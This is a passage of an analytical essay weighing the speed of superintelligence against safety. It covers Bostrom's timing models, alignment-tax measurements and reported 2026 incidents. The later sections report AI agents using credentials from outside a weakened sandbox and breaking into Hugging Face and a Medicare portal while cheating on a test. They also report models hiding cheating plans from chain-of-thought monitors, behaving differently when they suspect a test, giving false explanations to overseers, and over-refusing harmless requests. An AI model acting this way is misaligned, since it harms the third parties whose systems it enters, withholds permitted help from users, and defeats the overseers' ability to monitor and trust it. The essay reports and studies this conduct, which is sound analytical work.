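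The acceptable risk under the formula also varies from person to person. For an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying this year, it is almost 50%, so she should want to launch almost immediately. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide. He gains nothing from an early launch until he gets older, so he should prefer to wait. Bostrom agrees that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier date than comfortable people, and says that giving priority to the worst-off would bring the date forward. A grandmother might choose to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but he thinks such concerns roughly cancel out, because younger people want their parents to live.

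### A short pause once AGI exists

These examples assume that safety research progresses steadily. Bostrom expects it to speed up sharply when AGI first exists, because researchers could then study the real system, test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again after they solve the easiest problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Research reduces the risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives, when it is about 39%. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, to 27%, and 25% for the following year, to 20%. After that it falls by only 5% a year. In the model, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 20%, after a pause of 1.3 years, because further progress would be too slow to make up for the deaths during a longer pause.

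If people could speed up the arrival of AGI, the best strategy in the same model would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch at a risk of about 26% instead of 20%, but five years earlier. Bostrom describes the strategy of moving quickly towards AGI, then slowing down before full deployment, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could backfire.

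He assumes the size of this burst of progress rather than estimating it from evidence. If research sped up only slightly once AGI existed, a year of work after its arrival would be worth little more than a year before, and there would be less reason to hurry. The strategy also depends on people being able to stop once they have AGI. If they can't, they will have given up five years of safety research and got no pause.

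Another version of the model adds safety tests, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The people in charge start out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. They launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. But Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

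### Counting people who don't exist yet

All of these waiting times depend on a moral choice. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only people alive now. On an impersonal view, extinction would also deprive a possibly enormous number of future people of their lives.

Bostrom himself made the best-known impersonal argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He reasoned that humanity could last for billions of years and settle other galaxies, so a delay of a few decades would take up a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also wrote that people with a person-affecting view should care more about speed, so his later calculations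 don't contradict the 2003 paper.

An impersonal view doesn't mean that people would actually have to wait for millions of years. In the timing formula, the yearly death rate can be replaced by the share of humanity's future that is lost in each year of waiting. If research kept reducing the risk by 10% a year from a starting point of 50%, the results would be:

| Who counts, and what is lost by waiting | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
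|---|---|---|
| People alive today, if 2.5% die each year | 19% | 9.5 years |
| People alive today, if 1% die each year | 8% | 18 years |
| All future people, if other dangers pose a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that superintelligence would remove | 1% | 39 years |
| All future people, if there are no other dangers and humanity has a billion years ahead | 0.000001% | about 180 years |

The third row shows why someone with an impersonal view might still accept some risk from AI. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity during the wait. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching AGI. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who wanted to survive would accept a higher risk.

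Jones's second model, which counts future people, seems to contradict this at first. If AI only makes people richer, caring more about the future does lower the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, partly because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a stable population, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

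He gets these high limits because the choice in his model is between AI now and AI never, so refusing it would deprive every later generation of a longer life. If people can build it later, future generations will still live longer, and only those who die during the wait will miss out. An impersonal view therefore favours patience only if the delay doesn't become permanent.

Most people probably care about future generations to some extent, but less than about their own families. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the paper's timing model to see what this would mean, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people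 could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

So even modest concern for future people changes the answer by a decade. Commenters disagree about how much people care about future generations. One side points out that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. The other replies that emissions keep rising and that people in a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues did not judge human extinction uniquely bad when asked a plain question about it. Bostrom argues in the same discussion that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but very few people hold either view in pure form, and the commenter's test shows that a position in between can be much more cautious than the paper.

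### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

According to a footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers can treat the risk as the expected share of humanity that would die. One reader objected that the simplest model would then justify a horrifying policy of killing 97% of people now so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy under that policy would be the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies.

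The reader argued that the gamble is worse than the massacre. The massacre would leave about 250 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, but the gamble would probably leave nobody. So anyone who rejects the massacre and cares even slightly about future people should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not how much risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would treat people very unequally, since some would die immediately and others would live for centuries.

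The first answer is fair but doesn't remove the problem, because the timing model still supports launching at a 19% risk of killing everyone. A massacre with the same expected death toll would kill about 1.6 billion people. The point about inequality is weak, because it suggests that it would be better if the survivors died too. The difference between killing people and letting technology advance matters more, but whoever launches a system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone is also imposing that risk on everyone else.

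### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon asks for the patient's consent before operating, but the mathematician Olle Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

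There is little sign of such consent, since most people in the Future of Life Institute's US poll wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Their answers might change if they thought superintelligence would let them live for a thousand years, but Häggström expects that most people offered that prospect would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe. He gives no survey evidence, and people who are dying might answer differently from people who are well.

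In a study that Bostrom cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Bostrom takes this as evidence that old people greatly value more life, which supports his case for extending it. But it is also a little evidence that people are reluctant to give up time they already have, even for something they badly want.

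Häggström also criticises the paper for leaving out future generations and for measuring what would be good for people instead of asking what they want. He worries that policymakers could take the calculations literally. Bostrom replies to similar complaints in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct on its own, but it could be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. On consent, he says a patient presumably makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and such an analysis can also inform a choice about AI, whoever ought to make it.

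That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's main point. A patient who accepts a 19% risk endangers only himself, and his family survives if the operation fails. A company that accepts the same risk for everyone needs their permission, even if the gamble raises average life expectancy.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The 97% limit also depends on the assumption that people will live about 40 more years on average without superintelligence. Medicine or limited AI systems might slow ageing first. One commenter points out that the paper tests eight scenarios for safety progress but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

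Even a modest chance that medicine could greatly extend lives without superintelligence would make the acceptable risk of launching it immediately much lower. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that medicine will give people alive today a life expectancy of 1,400 years without superintelligence. Their overall life expectancy without it would then be about 380 years, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 73%. If the chance were one in two, the acceptable risk would be 49%.

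According to Bostrom, if such a breakthrough made people confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would be no more dangerous than waiting less than ten years is now. It could then make sense to let safety research continue for decades. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate falls to 1/1,400 when AGI arrives.

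He thinks a breakthrough of this kind is more likely if AGI is still decades away, and expects that even good treatments would take years to get through trials and reach most people. A reply in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Since no known treatment halts ageing in people, a one-in-four chance may be too optimistic. But the forecast that superintelligence would quickly give everyone 1,400 years is also speculative, and the paper assumes it while assigning no probability to the alternative.

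## What safety measures and failures of control have cost

Jones and Bostrom had to guess what safety work costs and how quickly it reduces the risk. Companies have now built enough AI systems to provide some real figures on the costs of safety measures and of going without them. None of these systems is a superintelligence, so the figures are better evidence about whether control and progress conflict today than about whether they will later.

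### Safety training

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made one of the first careful measurements of the alignment tax in 2022, when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They started with GPT-3, which could continue any text but often ignored instructions. They had people rank its answers, then trained it to produce the kind that ranked highly. This made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

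The gains from alignment training were much larger than the alignment tax. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The extra training for the largest version used less than 2% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Alignment was a large part of what made the product useful, because few people wanted a model that ignored their instructions.

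*Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, found that safety training caused a much larger loss of ability in a model that reasons at length before answering. The model initially complied with about 60% of harmful requests. Further training on one-line refusals cut this to under 1%, but lowered the model's average score on hard mathematics and science questions by about 31 percentage points. Training on longer, reasoned answers lowered the score by only about 7 points, but the model still complied with about 31% of harmful requests.

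Huang and colleagues added safety in a short course of training at the end, without any further training to maintain the model's reasoning. The InstructGPT results suggest that mixing the two kinds of training would reduce the loss of reasoning ability. The experiment therefore mostly shows how much reasoning ability a model can lose when developers add safety late and with minimal training.

Safety measures can also make models refuse harmless requests. For *OR-Bench* (2025), Justin Cui and colleagues asked more than two dozen models harmless questions that sound dangerous. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was about 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

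That link is not fixed, though. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for giving the most helpful answer that stayed within the safety rules, instead of training them to decide whether to answer or refuse each question. A question about how a toxin attacks the nerves could come from a doctor or a poisoner, and a model can explain the symptoms and treatment without explaining how to make the toxin. Models trained this way became safer and more helpful.

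Training models not to cheat has a similar double benefit, since someone who asks for working software gains nothing from code that merely passes the tests. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports the security company Gray Swan's measurements of how often models cheat in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra and Fable are among the most capable models on sale, so honesty evidently hasn't prevented them from being highly capable. The comparison can't show that honesty made them more capable, because the models differ in many other ways, including size and price.

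### Safeguards around a finished model

Developers can also leave a model as it is and filter what goes in and what comes out, as Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick Claude into giving dangerous help, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users by about 0.4 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24%.

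A year later, Anthropic had reduced both the mistaken refusals and the extra computing. Its new version first runs a check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing, and sends only suspicious conversations to a more demanding filter. The company reported that the new version refused 0.05% of harmless requests and added about 1% to computing costs.

Filters also became harder to get around. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time its experts needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. For filters, the tax has fallen while protection has improved, which the simplest version of the trade-off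 claim would not predict.

The most direct measurement of how safeguards affect performance comes from comparing two versions of Anthropic's most capable model. Claude Mythos is available only to approved organisations. Claude Fable, which anyone can use, is the same model with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so any difference between their scores is due to the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work. The tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity, so the safeguards apparently misclassified some ordinary work as hacking.

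Anthropic accepted such mistakes partly to release Fable 5 sooner. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic had strictly limited access to a preview of Mythos since early April 2026. The public got Fable 5 in June. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had made the safeguards overcautious to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would have had to accept more risk or keep the public waiting, so they sped up access even though they made the model somewhat worse.

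Anthropic then made the safeguards more precise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic says it is just as well protected. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model is also cheaper and up to 30% faster.

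Averages can hide how heavily restrictions affect one group, however. Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model. If one session in 50 were about biology research and Fable blocked all of them, the average block rate would be only 2%, but biologists would have lost the model they most wanted. Approved laboratories can apply for Mythos, which helps those with the time and standing to get through the process. Of the three goals, these restrictions therefore mainly hinder ending disease, which also depends most on advanced AI.

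As a safety measure, Anthropic deliberately limited how much Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 improved during training at certain skills that could speed up AI research, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that the models are about as good at these skills as the earlier Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic says the limits didn't affect related abilities such as writing software. If that is right, developers can slow AI research without limiting all of an AI system's other abilities.

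### Fewer escapes from a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is a computer environment that developers seal off so that an AI system can't affect anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened one and gave its models more than 1,800 tasks there, most of which a model could complete only by escaping. A model that respected the limits would therefore fail most of the tasks, as it should. Help Net Security gives the share of tasks in which each model used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside the sandbox:

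| Model | Used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 3.1% |

The rate fell by more than 90% in five months, and with this many tasks the fall can't be due to chance. Meanwhile, Mythos became more capable. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding security flaws. These two trends together show that greater capability does not always mean less control.

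But Mythos 5.2 might have behaved well because it suspected a test. Both it and Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for signs of suspicion inside the model. In 43% of the conversations in one set of safety audits, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

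A worst case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a share q of the tasks. Then

true rate = measured rate/(1 − q).

If q were 43%, the true rate for Mythos 5.2 would be about 5.4%, still far below the 39% that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5. But in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test 96% of the time, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If q were 96%, the true rate would be about 78%, and there could have been no improvement at all.

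This worst case is unlikely. A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is, and both values of q come from tests other than the sandbox one. Suspicion also might not make models look better than they are. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* describes an OpenAI study in which models that reasoned more about how they were being assessed followed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Still, the possible range is too wide to tell from the sandbox result whether Mythos became safer.

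Training against bad behaviour can also teach a model to hide it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind InstructGPT, warns in a series of lectures that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In a 2025 experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat in its chain of thought. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

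A model can also improve in one respect while getting worse in another. Mythos 5.1 escaped about half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

Developers could learn more by making the test harder for the model to recognise. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing the internal activity linked to suspicion, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. If Mythos 5.2 had the same treatment and still escaped in only about 3% of tasks, and behaved no worse in real use, the evidence that it had improved would be much stronger.

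### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and reached its internal credentials and five customer datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) explains that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it shipped. The incident also affected four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

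OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to look for weaknesses in its research systems and extend its monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two week break from training new models*. In late August, after the pause had ended, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, was still on hold. The company had also delayed the release of Astra, its next model, and moved staff to safety and security work. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

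Precautions that OpenAI already had would probably have prevented much of this. It ran the test without the full safeguards that protect its customers because it wanted to find out what its models could do. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in such tests. It also was not running the monitors that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In late May, some staff had already noticed agents with forbidden internet access, but the warning didn't reach the people who later handled the incident.

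The two-week pause took up about 4% of a year. If monitoring every test had slowed OpenAI's research by less than that and had stopped the attack, it would have saved time even before counting the longer delays. OpenAI could still have tested its models at full strength with monitoring in place. This rough estimate relies on hindsight, though, because the company had presumably run many unmonitored tests without serious trouble.

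When OpenAI paused, it had good reason to doubt that it had found every hole, because agents had been getting around its restrictions since May and the company didn't grasp how serious this was until July. Someone who thinks control slows progress can point out that OpenAI chose the pause and that the agents did limited damage, and argue that a calmer company would have fixed the hole and carried on. But poor control had made the delay necessary, much as it had with the grounding of the 737 MAX.

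Hugging Face also suffered losses from the incident, though it had no say in OpenAI's tests. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

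As the title suggests, the government responded by planning tighter control of AI. If that makes hospitals and health agencies slower to use AI, the indirect harm could be much larger than the direct harm, and would fall on patients who had nothing to do with the breach. This is a guess, because the effect depends on what the rules require. Good rules might instead make hospitals more willing to use AI, as safety rules may have made passengers more willing to fly.

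The three-month silence may have done as much harm as the breach, because a government that learns late of a minor incident has reason to wonder whether others have gone unreported.

### Pachocki: progress limited by confidence in monitoring

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects control to become the main limit on AI progress. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, he argued in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI becomes more intelligent mainly because developers train it with more computing power. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. He doubts that anyone is prepared for the consequences.

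In his view, good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. Developers can reward a model for acting well, but they can't cover every case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules to pursue their task. Developers can also train a model on examples of good conduct, but if they then train it hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its principles to reach those goals.

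Nobody has a satisfactory theory of when good behaviour carries over. Pachocki therefore thinks that being able to check whether alignment has worked is arguably more important, for now, than the alignment techniques themselves. To do this, OpenAI has relied mostly on reading models' chains of thought. This works only if developers avoid rewarding or punishing what a model writes there. Otherwise the model may learn to write what they want to read, as in Baker's experiment.

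He says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He thinks researchers may be able to overcome these problems, partly by watching a model's internal activity as well as its words. But he expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

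Evidence from outside the company supports the first half of this argument. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of new models before their release. It finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

If the second half is also right, the trade-off partly reverses. When developers won't build a stronger model until they can monitor it, better monitoring speeds up progress and more computing power doesn't. In the simple model of expected benefit, V would then rise with safety effort s, at least until something else limited progress. This holds only for developers who stop when their monitoring is inadequate. A developer that carried on regardless would pull ahead until something went wrong.

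Pachocki doesn't believe any lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at top speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority.

Yet he also gives what he calls the strongest reason he can see to keep training smarter models. AI systems are becoming better than people at breaking into computers, and some people will deliberately build harmful AI. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. He thinks the world has only a short time to use the best current models to secure its most important systems.

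There is some evidence that this works. Mozilla has spent the year using Claude models to find and fix flaws in Firefox, and each round has left fewer of them. But Anthropic kept those models from the general public, so defence is a reason to build a strong model and give defenders access to it, not necessarily to sell it to everyone. Building a strong model is also risky even if it is never released. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face did the damage during a test, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

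The argument from defence could also justify training new models indefinitely, if each generation of AI creates dangers that only the next can handle. Pachocki seems aware of this, since he writes that defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, but he doesn't say how to tell when it has. One test would be whether defenders have already used existing models to fix the flaws those models can find. If thousands of known flaws remain unfixed, a smarter model would mostly add more to the backlog.

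He does not think safety research can be cleanly separated from other AI research. The training behind InstructGPT made models both better behaved and more useful, and developers could monitor chains of thought only after they had built models that reason in words. He therefore favours continued research, with people kept involved in it, and coordinated slowdowns when safety falls behind.

Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but doesn't give that priority, because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. Safety work can thus take researchers' time away from other uses of AI, even when it doesn't delay a release.

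### Models that stay inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions for the report. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these people described tests in which the models were difficult or at times impossible to control.

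Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports the employees' two main worries. Training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to cheat and get around restrictions. Models also increasingly hide their reasoning, and some have given false explanations that seemed designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They also disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use only.

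OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Inc. Russia reports that a week earlier, OpenAI said it had halted some training and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to its safety standards. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option under discussion is to offer the strongest models only for particular business, scientific and mathematical uses.

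Both sides of the debate about control can use an unreleased model as evidence, because they explain the delay in its benefits differently. People who want control first will say the public has to wait because developers don't know how to control the model. Those who worry about delay will say that nervous developers are withholding a finished product that could be helping patients and engineers.

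When Anthropic held back the first Mythos in April 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* argued that the company was advertising. Anthropic had spoken of thousands of serious security flaws, but its experts had checked only 198 of the reports by hand. However, they agreed exactly with Claude's estimate of severity in about 90% of those cases, and Mozilla's later experience suggests that the model really could find serious flaws. Warning of a danger can help sell a product whether the danger is real or exaggerated, so a company's motive for warning about a model reveals little about the risk.

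The public can still benefit from a model that its developer keeps internal. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Anyone can read these proofs without access to the models. The public loses more when people need to use the model themselves, for example to diagnose patients.

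How a delay ends can suggest its cause. If a company releases a model only after fixing a specific problem, and tests show that the fix works, then poor control was delaying the benefit. If it releases the same model unchanged and nothing goes wrong, the delay was probably excessive. The first Mythos fits the former pattern better, because the public version came with new safeguards against misuse. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, since those safeguards covered what users might ask for, not what the model might do unprompted. The model underlying Fable 5 later used outside credentials or files in 39% of the sandbox tasks.

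If one company withholds a model and a rival releases an equally capable one, the harms and benefits of the release are a guide to the harm the first company avoided and the benefits its customers missed. Outside experts would have to confirm that the two models were similar and equally well protected. The companies have not published enough about the models in the Axios report for anyone outside to judge.

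The best evidence would come from a trial. A company could choose at random which of several hundred approved hospitals and laboratories got a withheld model first, then compare their discoveries and accidents with those of the institutions still waiting. This would measure the benefit of release directly but would be less informative about rare disasters. If 300 institutions used the model for a year without a serious accident, the true risk could still be as high as 1% per institution per year, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, a million users could have up to 10,000 serious accidents a year. The model might also behave better during the trial than after it if it detected signs that it was being tested.

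## Whether waiting would make control more likely

Delaying advanced AI would make it easier to control only if researchers used the time for safety work that succeeded, and if rivals waited too. Delay would also leave the world exposed to other disasters that advanced AI might have prevented. In one influential economic model, slowing down can therefore be more dangerous than continuing.

### The danger of standing still

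Nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses already create some chance of catastrophe every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call this state risk, because it comes from being in a dangerous state of technology. The total risk depends on how long the world stays in that state. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 100 years would be 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. If faster progress brought the world to safety in 50 years, the chance would be about 4.9%.

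Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model. With a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 63% after 1,000 years and keeps rising towards certainty. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. Each year might be safer than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of those stand-offs would end in disaster.

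The argument holds whether or not technology makes the world safer. If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. If the risk does fall towards zero, faster progress means fewer dangerous years before it gets there. So faster progress either improves the chance of long-run survival or leaves it unchanged. It could still make an inevitable catastrophe happen sooner, which would matter a great deal to the people alive at the time.

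However, the effect is small at the level of danger they assume. In their main example, jumping ten years ahead in an instant raises the world's chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%. A ten-year delay would lower it by about as much. If ten years of safety research made superintelligence even two percentage points less likely to destroy humanity, waiting would be the safer choice. The case for speed is stronger if the present is more dangerous than they assume. At a risk of 1% a year, ten more years would carry a total risk of almost 10%.

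### When the danger is in the transition

Developing a new technology can be dangerous even if having it is safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. Suppose the world will carry out ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6% whether the experiments take ten years or a hundred, and only cancelling some of them would lower it.

Speed can also make each experiment more dangerous. In their model, yearly danger is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Faster progress also gets through the experiments sooner, so

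total danger is proportional to speed<sup>ζ − 1</sup>.

Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI, and the effect of speed on the total danger depends on it. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly danger and halves the time, so the total danger doubles. If ζ is one half, doubling the speed cuts the total by about 29%.

In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They also acknowledge that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes this condition but goes too far in concluding that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun."

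If a single mistake with superintelligence would be final, most of its danger lies in the transition to it. The best reason to wait is then that researchers could learn to make that transition more safely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about state risk doesn't cover this possibility, because it applies only when everything that affects danger, including safety measures, speeds up together. In one of their examples, safety improves on its own schedule while other technology accelerates, and enough acceleration reduces a positive chance of long-run survival to zero. People who want control first fear something close to this about AI.

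### Would richer societies buy more safety?

Growth could also make people more careful. As in Jones's models, people value staying alive more as they get richer, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that risk can then rise before it falls, even if every new technology would be dangerous without regulation. In their simulation, which starts in 1949, the risk is about 0.1% a year now and begins to fall in about 25 years.

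The result depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Under log utility, which Jones tried first, spending on safety rises too slowly and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Survival is possible only if extra consumption loses value faster than it does under log utility.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an early version of the model. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his argument, he thinks the most worrying risks come from technology, while in the model danger came from consumption. In the newer version, danger depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands his criticism. But it assumes that governments choose the best policy, and the two researchers cite arguments that actual policy on existential risk is far from the best.

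Growth may also be too slow to help with AI. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At 2% growth a year, people will be less than 3% richer by then, which will hardly change what they are willing to pay for safety.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth reduces danger largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, and they don't treat the model as a case against regulation. They write that their paper provides no support for Andreessen's manifesto if the manifesto means that society should never give up much consumption for safety.

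Rivalry is also a problem. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early version, points out that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. AI companies that fear losing to a competitor are in a similar position.

### Why rivals cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (reckless) to 1 (perfectly safe). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The chance that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster equals the winner's level of care.

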